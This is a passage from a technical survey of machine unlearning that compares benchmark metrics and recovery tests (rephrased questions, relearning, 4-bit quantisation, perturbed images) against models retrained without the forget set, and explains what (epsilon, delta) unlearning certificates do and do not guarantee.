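Yoon and colleagues examined three other benchmarks, of which only MUSE includes a retrained model. MUSE has six criteria, but only its privacy-leakage score, which uses membership inference, makes a direct comparison with the retrained model. Its scores for verbatim and factual memory reward low overlap with the original text. RWKU uses fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts to test whether a model still has real-world knowledge about a target. WMDP counts correct answers to questions about hazardous subjects and does not define a set of training records to remove.

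Papers that use the same benchmark can make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues found several later papers that used TOFU's questions but left out the retrained model.

### Why a lower score can be further from the reference

Many of these evaluations use ROUGE-L. The version that Maini and colleagues use measures the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. The correct answer to the question about genre is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model with no information about her might answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance." This answer gets the only important fact wrong but scores 0.8, because it matches eight of the correct answer's ten words.

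Models that have never seen the invented authors score well above zero. Before training on them, Llama 2 scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.44. After training, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. An altered model that scores 0.05 is therefore less like a model that never saw the data than one that scores 0.4 is. With one method Maini and colleagues tested, the model reached such a low score by answering a question about an author's plans with "running running running".

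*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports the same pattern. On the two larger forget sets, its own method came closest to the retrained model's ROUGE score, while rival methods scored far lower, a sign that most of their answers were nonsense. Scholten and colleagues, by contrast, count lower scores as better, and their best method scored 0.20 on Phi-1.5. If both papers calculated the score in the same way, that is less than half of what Phi-1.5 scored before it was trained on any of the authors. The low score is a good result for suppression, but it doesn't bring the model closer to one that was never trained on the data.

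On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. One that gets only 5% right must still recognise the correct answers well enough to avoid them.

### Can a promise about outputs be proved?

Sampling becomes impractical when the tolerable rate of forbidden outputs is very low. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a service that answers ten requests a second and should give at most one forbidden answer a year, or one in about 315 million. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need nearly a billion clean samples, or three years' worth of traffic, to show that the rate is that low. A mathematical proof could avoid the need for so many samples, and researchers have found several inequalities that limit what a model produces.

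#### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with one that could not have copied. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Summing it over any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to C, gives the same inequality for the whole set. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing such a text and k is 10, then p's chance is at most about one in a billion.

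To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves so that no copyrighted work appears in both, and train a model on each. They then give every output the smaller of its two probabilities:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z(x) is again the rescaling factor. Suppose each model recites a different memorised work half the time, and otherwise they agree. For each of these works the smaller probability is zero, so the combined model never recites either. Z is 1/2, and the inequality holds with k = log₂(1/Z) = 1.

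The construction depends on keeping each work out of one half. If hundreds of web pages quote the same song, both halves will probably contain it, and neither model is safe. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear in a limited number of records, but someone still has to find the copies. The inequality also gives no protection when a user puts the work in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor also reproduces whatever its user pastes in.

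None of this limits what the model has learned. Vyas and colleagues note that a network whose weights encode the entire training set might still not violate copyright, as long as it never produces anything similar to the protected works.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that even the limit on copying can fail. A training algorithm could file each work under a short description of its ideas and return the work whenever a prompt matches the description. Given a matching prompt for a work in the first half of the data, q₁ assigns the work a probability of 1, and q₂, which was not trained on it, assigns perhaps 10⁻¹². The smaller of the two probabilities is then 10⁻¹² for this work and zero for every other output, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work with certainty. The inequality still holds on this prompt, but k is about 40, which is too large for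 the inequality to be useful.

Keeping k small on every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the inequality covers only one answer at a time. Suppose the safe model answers 0 or 1 like a fair coin, and k = 0.1. The trained model can then give the correct bit of a secret text with probability 0.536. A user who asks a thousand times and takes the majority answer will get that bit right about 99% of the time, and can then do the same for the next bit. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some models satisfy the inequality but still let a user recover the whole training set with enough questions. The definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

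Cohen's replacement compares a user's entire session with the same session on a model trained without the work. Developers can meet this standard with differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the model, as long as no two records derive from the same copyrighted work. The chance of copying is then at most roughly e^ε × N × β, where ε measures the influence of one record, N is the number of copyrighted works the data derives from, and β is the chance that the user would have copied without the model's help. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier on β is about 30 million, and Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical.

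#### Domain certification

Emde and colleagues adapt the idea to chatbots that should keep to one subject. They train a small guide model G on that subject only, say medicine. When the main model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the system releases it only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold the developer sets. After T rejected proposals, it declines to answer. The complete system M then satisfies, for every prompt x,

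M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so rewording the prompt cannot change the right-hand side. The limit therefore holds against attackers too, unlike a limit estimated by sampling. Suppose T is 1, 2^k is 10, and the answer is 20 tokens of advice on tax fraud. If the medical guide gives each token a typical probability of 0.01, the limit is (10 × 0.01)²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If it gives each token 0.2, the limit is (10 × 0.2)²⁰, which is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

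In tests on three subjects, Emde and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. At least 95% of the off-topic texts then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. When they required a limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic text in the test set, the medical system's score on a standard set of questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. When they required 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

The inequality caps each forbidden text separately. Adding up the caps would cover the whole forget region, but nobody can list all the texts in it, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Emde and colleagues instead report the highest cap over a finite set of examples. Whether these examples represent the region is a matter of judgement, as it was for test prompts. They suggest that a cap of about 10⁻⁹ would keep forbidden answers to one a year in the service described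 above. That is right for a single text, but for a set of 1,000 texts, the caps together would allow about 315 such answers a year.

The guide also ignores context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a system for tax advice might also give that answer when asked how often to shower. As with any filter, the main model keeps everything it learned in training.

#### Distributional unlearning

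Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, set limits on the training data rather than on a finished model. Let p₁ be the distribution of unwanted data, such as toxic comments, p₂ that of the data to keep, and p that of the dataset after editing. They require

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (This ε is a tolerance for damage to the retained data and has nothing to do with the ε in a certificate.) They prove that the best predictor for the edited data does worse on the unwanted data than a predictor made for it, by at least α − δ₁ in average log-loss, and loses at most ε on the data to keep. The term δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If the unwanted comments differ only in their subject, while the same rule gives the right label for all comments, δ₁ can be as large as α and the guarantee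 is empty.

For Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, they derive the exact loss ε that comes with a removal level α: ε = (√α − √D)², where D is the divergence KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) and α is at least D. With D = 4, a removal level of 4 causes no loss, and a level of 9 causes a loss of 1.

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) restates the two requirements as limits on how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. For example, the edited data must be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as two standard bell curves with centres 2 units apart, and at least as hard to distinguish from the retained data as two with centres 0.2 units apart. The probability of some event then differs by at least 68 percentage points between the edited and the unwanted data, while no event's probability differs by more than 8 points between the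 edited and the retained data. The paper extends the exact results to several other families of distributions, but real text and pictures belong to none of them.

Pandey and Kulkarni contrast distributional unlearning with record removal, where the list of records to delete is given. Distributional unlearning involves choosing which records to delete, and deliberately deleting as few as possible. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 pictures, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 80% of the cat pictures to halve a classifier's accuracy on cats when they chose at random, but only 50% with their best selection rule. The other half stayed in the training data, where each picture could still influence the model.

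## Can suppressed information be brought back?

A test that finds no suppressed information covers only prompts like those the developer sampled, and people who want the information back will try others. In a recovery test, the tester changes the questions, the model's weights, its numerical precision or the input pictures, and checks whether the information returns.

If a developer claims that a model no longer outputs certain information, any reappearance of that information counts against the claim, even if the model only guessed correctly. To test a claim that records were removed, the tester also needs to know how often the reference model, which never saw the records, gives the same answers under the same treatment. Some prominent recovery experiments lack this comparison.

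### Changing the questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared four unlearning methods on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on all 200 invented authors in TOFU, then made it forget two of them, who were covered by 40 questions. The methods were NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalises the forgotten answer and rewards a plausible alternative.

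A second language model then rewrote each question in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and tried new wording when an attempt failed. A third model, the judge, compared each answer with the original and gave it a leakage score between 0 and 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful recovery.

On ordinary questions, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a Forget Quality of at least 0.919 and RMU had 0.765, so the test found no clear difference between any of them and a model trained without data on the two authors. Under attack, the average recovery rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. It was 87.5% for an "unprotected base model", presumably the model before unlearning, though the paper does not define the term.

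Disguising the request elaborately made little difference. Prompts that asked for the answer directly succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, about as often as role-play prompts. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded least often, in 45% to 70% of cases.

The researchers also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They warn against comparing these rates directly with the attack results, because they measured these leaks by word overlap (ROUGE-L above 0.3) instead of using the judge. Word overlap is also a poor measure across languages, because a correct answer in Arabic shares almost no words with an English one unless it is first translated back.

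The judge is the weakest part of the study. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. One question had the correct answer that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave this a leakage score of 0.739. Another model repeated a 27-word answer word for word and scored only 0.629. The judge also missed a correct disclosure, which scored 0.190.

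Gupta and colleagues point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 answers (r = 0.924). This is only partly reassuring because, as noted earlier, a wrong answer can also get a high ROUGE-L score. Repeated attempts may add to the problem. If each wrong answer has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will cross it.

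### Telling recovery from guessing

In the paper's main example of a recovery, the altered model was asked where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and correctly answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait". But a model that had never seen this author could guess that from his name. It could also guess the answer to another question, which asks whether he is male or female.

Gupta and colleagues had a suitable control, a model trained only on the other authors, but they used it only to compute Forget Quality and report no results for it under the eight attacks. Without those results, we can't tell how much of SimNPO's 74.7% is recovery and how much is guessing or errors by the judge. Recovery would account for about 5 points if the control had scored 70%, and about 65 points if it had scored 10%.

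The missing control also makes the contrast between the two measures hard to interpret. If the altered and retrained models are as alike as the high Forget Quality suggests, the retrained model would also have a high "recovery" rate under attack, and the two measures would not conflict. Alternatively, the altered model may still hold the information and Forget Quality may have failed to detect it, which is quite possible with only 40 questions.

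Some of the recovery is certainly real, since no model would guess a 27-word answer exactly. There is also weak evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Answers that are easy to guess should leak from all four altered models, but the models' leakage scores on the same questions hardly correlated (r was at most 0.29). Noise in the judge's scores could also explain the low correlations.

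In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that if a model gives an answer again when the question is paraphrased or translated, it had suppressed the knowledge rather than unlearned it. That conclusion holds only if a retrained model would not give the same answer to those questions.

### Training the model a little further

Anyone who has the model's weights, or access to a service that fine-tunes it, can also train it further. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that on the TOFU benchmark, such relearning was substantially more effective than changed prompts at bringing suppressed information back.

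Further training can bring back forgotten information even when the training data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a version of Llama 2 forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. They trained it further on questions that used the same sentence pattern to ask for the full names of *other* authors. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of this training brought the forgotten names back. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none of the names at that point, even though those texts contained them.

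Their explanation is that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrase at the start of each answer ("The full name of the author is ...") and affected the name much less. Once further training restored the phrase, the model produced the name again too. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues say that a retrained model should ideally not recover the names. That is a safe assumption in this experiment, because the further training data did not contain the names and only exact full names counted as recovered. A model might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" for an author born in Kuwait City, but not "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti".

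When the further training data does include the forgotten records, any model will learn something from them, so a measured control is essential. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, include one. They trained each model for one pass over the retained data, the forgotten data or both, and measured *extraction strength*:

extraction strength = 1 − k / (length of the answer)

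where k is the length of the shortest opening of the answer from which the model writes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. The table gives averages over three sizes of forget set for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU. FRP is their own method, which sets to zero those weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the rest.

| Model | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on forgotten data | After training on both |
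|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

Before further training, the RMU model seemed to have forgotten more than the control, a model that had never seen the authors. After one pass over both sets, the RMU model could complete an answer from about its first quarter. The control barely changed after the same training, so the new training data cannot explain the difference. FRP came much closer to the control, but it lowered the model's general usefulness score to 0.499, against the control's 0.658. The amount of training also matters, since a pass over the forgotten data alone takes about 50 steps, far fewer than a pass over both sets.

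A small gain in score after further training does not by itself show that unlearning worked. Chen and colleagues added random noise to many of the weights of a larger model, and its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58% to 56%. Further training did not raise the score, but only because the model had forgotten almost nothing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some altered models recovered little because their general abilities had collapsed. In the same tests, a model altered with RMU that kept its general abilities regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the dangerous subjects.

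*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares altered models that start from nearly the same accuracy, and measures recovery on forgotten facts that the further training data leaves out. Recovery on such facts can be slight. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the researchers retrained an altered model on two of five forgotten topics, then asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. In another test in that paper, a model altered with a variant of NPO raised its score on the forgotten material from 15% to 58% after training on unrelated general-knowledge questions.

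### Rounding the weights

Suppressed material can also return without any attacker. To save memory, developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple version rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives.

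Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities. After 4-bit rounding, the altered model may therefore be almost the same as the rounded original. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO that include such protection. At full precision the altered models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and after 4-bit rounding they kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

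They also rounded a retrained model. In one test, they gave each model the opening of a passage from the Harry Potter books and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, from 0 to 100. After 4-bit rounding, the score of a model altered with one version of NPO rose from 0.4 to 66.0, while the retrained model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6. This is strong evidence that the books still influenced the altered model, because rounding did not raise the score of the model retrained without them.

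Their remedy was to make larger changes to fewer parts of the model. With it, the same NPO score stayed at zero after rounding. But when combined with gradient ascent, the remedy reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They report that after unlearning, models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of a set of news articles at full precision and 54% when rounded to 4 bits. Their method reduces the problem by imitating the rounding during unlearning, so that the forgetting doesn't depend on tiny changes to sensitive weights. It also alters only the layers that matter most for the forgotten material.

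With this method, the NPO model's knowledge score after rounding fell from 51.4 to 34.3, and its score for reciting the articles fell from 33.2 to 21.8. The rounded retrained model in the 2024 study had scored 36.0 and 18.5 on the same measures, so the method brought NPO close to the retrained model on these tests. However, it also lowered the model's knowledge score on retained articles from 48.2 to 37.2, while the retrained model scored 46.5. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes another method whose effect largely survives rounding. After 4-bit rounding, the model's recitation score rose by only 4.7 points on the news articles and did not rise on the books.

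### Altering the pictures

An image classifier can stop recognising a forgotten photograph and still recognise a slightly altered copy. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this *residual knowledge* and measure it against a retrained model. For a forgotten picture x with the correct label y, they add small random changes to make copies x′ and compute

r = P(altered model labels x′ as y) / P(retrained model labels x′ as y)

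If the altered model recognises 60 of 100 copies and the retrained model 40, r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the picture still influences the altered model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed half of the training pictures in one class. When they changed the forgotten pictures too slightly for anyone to notice, more than 7% still showed residual knowledge. The researchers give the example of a person who withdraws from a face-recognition payment system. The system might still accept a slightly altered picture of her face.

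A value above 1 for one picture is weak evidence, because two retrained models can also differ by chance. Averaging over pictures does not fully solve this. If chance produces ratios of 60/40 and 40/60 equally often, they average about 1.08 even though neither model has an advantage. Testing a second retrained model in the same way would show how far above 1 the average has to be to count as evidence.

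Hsu and colleagues reduce residual knowledge by training the model to fail on altered copies as well. A developer who is avoiding retraining has no retrained model to use as a target, so they can use this method to lower the ratio but can't tell where to stop.

Erased content can return in image generators too. According to Hsu and colleagues, earlier studies of generators that turn one picture into another found that changing part of the input can bring forgotten content back. As described earlier, pruning Stable Diffusion also hid memorised pictures without removing them.

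Mandal and Gottwald propose a relearning test. They train the altered generator for 50 steps on 20 forgotten pictures and measure how much the share of forbidden pictures grows. As a necessary control, they do the same with a generator trained only on retained data. In the earlier example of the woman who withdrew her photographs, both generators would probably learn to draw her from 20 pictures. The test would suggest that her original photographs still had an effect only if the altered generator learned faster.

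### What a faster return proves

If a tester treats the altered model and the reference model exactly the same way, any consistent difference in the results must come from a difference between the models. If the altered model recovers the forgotten material faster, the forget set most likely still influences it. Because training is random, the tester should compare several runs of each model.

Hsu and colleagues altered a CIFAR-10 classifier by training it on the retained pictures while running gradient ascent on the forgotten ones. Its accuracy on retained, forgotten and new pictures was within 5 percentage points of that of a model retrained without the forgotten pictures. They then trained both models on the forgotten pictures until the loss was almost as low as the original model's. The retrained model needed about 17 passes through the data on average, and the altered model needed one.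 This difference was barely visible in the accuracy figures.

Slow recovery does not show that the information is gone. In the same experiment, models treated with two other methods needed more than 30 passes, which makes them harder to retrain than the reference model, which had never seen the pictures. They resist this particular training, but they also differ from the reference model.

A failed recovery shows only that the attempts made so far did not work. When Chen and colleagues trained the RMU model on retained data alone, its extraction strength reached 0.123, compared with 0.071 for the control. Training on both sets raised it to 0.755. A tester who had tried only the retained data might have concluded that little of the forgotten material remained.

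## What exactly does a certificate of unlearning state?

A certificate of unlearning is a theorem about the algorithm that produced the model. It states that the models this algorithm produces follow almost the same distribution as models made without the forget set. The certificate therefore covers every possible attack on the model, unlike a recovery test.

### The two inequalities

A company trains a model on a dataset D, receives a request to remove a forget set F, and runs its unlearning algorithm. Call the result the unlearned model. The procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

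P(unlearned model is in W) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in W) + δ
P(reference model is in W) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in W) + δ

The upper line means that the probability that the unlearned model falls in W is at most e to the power ε times the probability that the reference model does, plus δ. The lower line means the same with the two models exchanged. Here e is the constant of about 2.718, ε ("epsilon") limits the factor by which a probability may be multiplied, and δ ("delta") is a small extra allowance. W stands for any event that one could check in a model. For the image generator in the earlier example, W might contain every setting of the weights with which the generator draws the woman in more than 1% of its responses to her name.

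Suppose ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and δ is negligible. If 10% of reference models are in W, then between 9.05% and 11.05% of unlearned models are. If 90% of reference models are in W, we can get an upper limit by applying the lower line to the 10% outside W. At least 9.05% of unlearned models must then be outside W, so at most 90.95% are in it. Multiplying 90% by 1.105 gives a much weaker limit of about 99%.

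Both lines are necessary. With ε = 0.7, the upper line alone would allow half of all reference models to have some quirk that no unlearned model has. Anyone who saw the quirk would know for certain that the model had never been trained on F. The lower line rules this out.

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset, every event and every forget set of up to m records. The dataset is fixed, so the probabilities come only from the randomness in training, described earlier, and in unlearning, such as any noise the algorithm adds. In principle, the company could repeat the process thousands of times, training on the same ten million pictures and removing the same 100 each time, and compare the resulting models with thousands of reference models. The certificate and its ε describe this training and unlearning procedure,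 not a single file of weights.

Unlearned weights can be numerically very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the data, as Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a linear model's training starts from zero and each record affects only its own weight. The seventh weight is then non-zero only if the seventh record was in the data. If an unlearning algorithm shrinks this weight to 0.001, anyone who looks at it can still tell that the record was there. In the inequalities, the event "the seventh weight is not zero" has probability 1 for the unlearned model and 0 for the retrained model, so δ would have to be 1 however large ε is. Certified methods therefore usually add random noise to hide whatever their correction leaves behind.

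### What δ allows

Suppose a company ignores one of every 100 deletion requests, chosen at random, and retrains from scratch for the other 99. Its procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, because ignoring a request 1% of the time can change the probability of any event by at most 1 percentage point. A company can therefore meet the definition with δ = 0.01 while completely failing to remove the data of one person in a hundred.

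*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that exposed each record with probability δ would expose about δ × n records. For ten million pictures, δ should be well under one in ten million. The guide distinguishes such catastrophic failures from graceful ones, in which the limit ε fails but a looser limit, such as 2ε, still holds. Algorithms that add Gaussian noise, the most common kind, fail gracefully.

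A telltale model is one that is more than e^(2ε) times as likely under one of the two procedures as under the other. The probability that the procedure yields one is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), an expression that Hsu and colleagues use in their analysis of altered pictures. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, this limit is about three in a million.

### An attacker's odds

Now suppose an attacker receives a model and wants to know whether the company once trained it on the woman's photographs. He can run any test he likes, and in the end the test divides all possible models into those for which he answers yes and those for which he answers no. Let W be the models for which he answers yes. His true positive rate is the probability of a yes when the photographs were used and then removed. His false positive rate is the probability of a yes when they were never used. Put into the upper inequality,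 these give

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The lower inequality, applied to the models for which he answers no, gives a companion limit:

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that such limits on an attacker's two kinds of error are equivalent to the original definition if they hold for every test. The table gives the highest true positive rate that each ε allows when δ is negligible. The last column shows how sure an attacker can become if he starts with even odds.

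| ε | e^ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.001% | Certainty, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 15% | 0.15% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 22% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 1, the attacker can do little better than guess. At ε = 5, the certificate allows an attack that identifies nearly everyone whose data the company removed while wrongly accusing one person in 100, or one that identifies 15% of them while wrongly accusing one person in 1,000. At ε = 10, it allows an attack that identifies 22% of them while wrongly accusing one person in 100,000.

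These are upper limits, and real attacks may stay far below them. *How to DP-fy ML* reports that practitioners usually keep ε below 1 for simple database queries but allow values up to 10 in deep learning. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) calls guarantees with ε of 7 or more "essentially vacuous" in theory, but notes that models trained with such values have withstood the best practical attacks. One reason may be that the theory allows for an attacker who knows every other record, while real attackers are uncertain about the rest of the data. If a developer reports ε = 8, the certificate rules out very little, so the evidence that the records are safe has to come from experiments.

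A single pair of numbers can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The same algorithm satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ, and together they limit an attacker more tightly than any one pair does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from private image classification. At a false positive rate of 10%, the full analysis limits the attacker's true positive rate to 61%, while the ε for δ = 0.00001 alone limits it only to 99.95%.

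They add that values of ε calculated for different δ are not comparable. A realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They propose reporting one number, μ. The attacker's task is then at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a standard bell curve is centred at 0 or at μ. In their example μ is about 1.6. Their argument concerns private training, but it should carry over to unlearning methods that add the same kind of noise.

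### Whatever is computed from the model

Users mostly see a model's answers, not its weights. The certificate extends to those answers by a rule called post-processing. Let g be any computation that starts from a model, such as asking it a question. The answer falls in a set S exactly when the model belongs to the set of models for which g produces an answer in S. The inequalities already hold for every set of models, so they hold for this one. If g involves chance, the same argument works for each outcome of the chance, and averaging over the outcomes preserves the inequalities.

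Rounding the weights is such a computation, and so is relearning. Even if a tester trains both models on the forgotten photographs, the same g is applied to each, so the results stay (ε, δ)-close. Both models will then have learned the photographs, but the unlearned one can have only a limited head start. If 1% of reference models relearn the photographs in one pass through them, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most 2.7% of unlearned models can relearn them that quickly. A small ε would rule out a head start as large as the one Hsu and colleagues measured in their classifier experiment, if it appeared consistently across runs.

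The rule covers only what someone computes from the unlearned model. A person who also kept a copy of the original model has a second source of information about the forget set, and the certificate does not limit what they can learn by using both models together.

### Which reference model?

Certificates with the same ε and δ can use different references. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, where ε and δ are both zero and the unlearned model has the same distribution as a retrained one. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition.

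Guo and colleagues define *certified removal* for a single record. Their reference is ordinary training on the remaining data, so the unlearned model must resemble what the company would have got by retraining without that record. This requires ordinary training to be random. If training on given data always produces the same model, that model has all of the reference's probability, and the unlearning algorithm has to produce exactly that model. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training. Sekhari and colleagues object that this makes the model less accurate even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

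Their own reference is the output of the *same unlearning algorithm* when it receives a model trained without F and an empty request. The original training then needs no noise, because the unlearning algorithm adds it in both cases. The drawback is that the reference is no longer an ordinary retrained model, and may be a much worse one. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns, say, random weights satisfies the definition. They therefore also require that an empty request leave the model nearly unchanged.

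*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that *some* reference algorithm exist that uses the retain set but not the forget set. Ordinary retraining qualifies, and so does the empty request, so this definition includes the other two and is the most permissive of the three. A certificate of this kind limits the forget set's influence on the model, but the developer has to show by other means that the model performs well or resembles what retraining would have produced.

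Their formula compares the probabilities of individual models. With continuous noise, every individual model has probability zero and the inequalities would hold trivially, so the definition has to refer to sets of models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) states it that way. The paper also uses the fact that the reference depends only on the retain set. Suppose one company adds Anna's photographs to a collection, another adds Ben's to the same collection, and each then removes them with the same certified algorithm. With δ = 0, both results are within ε of the same reference and therefore within 2ε of each other, so an observer can hardly tell whose photographs were removed. With δ above zero, the additive allowance between the two results grows from δ to (1 + e^ε)δ, or about 3.7δ for ε = 1.

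*Rényi unlearning* changes the measure of closeness instead of the reference. For each possible model, take the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures, P/Q. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) × log of the average of (P/Q)^α

where the average runs over models drawn from Q. A large α gives more weight to the models that would give the deletion away. An algorithm satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if the divergence is at most ε, and Radić and colleagues require this in both directions. As Hsu and colleagues note, such a guarantee converts into an ordinary one for any δ the developer chooses:

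ordinary ε = Rényi ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

With α = 10 and a Rényi ε of 0.5, the same theorem gives ε = 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 3.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the reference could never have produced the unaltered model, P/Q is infinite for that model, so a finite Rényi divergence also rules out the company that ignores one request in a hundred.

All these definitions protect against an attacker who knows a great deal. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that this can be more protection than necessary, even in simple cases, and instead proposes a definition that depends on the state of the system.

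### Private training as unlearning in advance

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a 2006 standard for computing with personal data. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the inequalities hold between its output distributions on any dataset and on the same dataset with one record added or removed. Such an algorithm typically caps the length of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, so no record can move the weights far.

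Guo and colleagues point out that if the model trained with a record is already (ε, δ)-close to one trained without it, the company can respond to a request to delete that record by leaving the model as it is, and the certificate will still hold.

The converse is false. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training examples and gives each new picture the label of the most similar one. Deleting a stored example is exact unlearning, but the classifier is not private at all, because it contains the remaining data.

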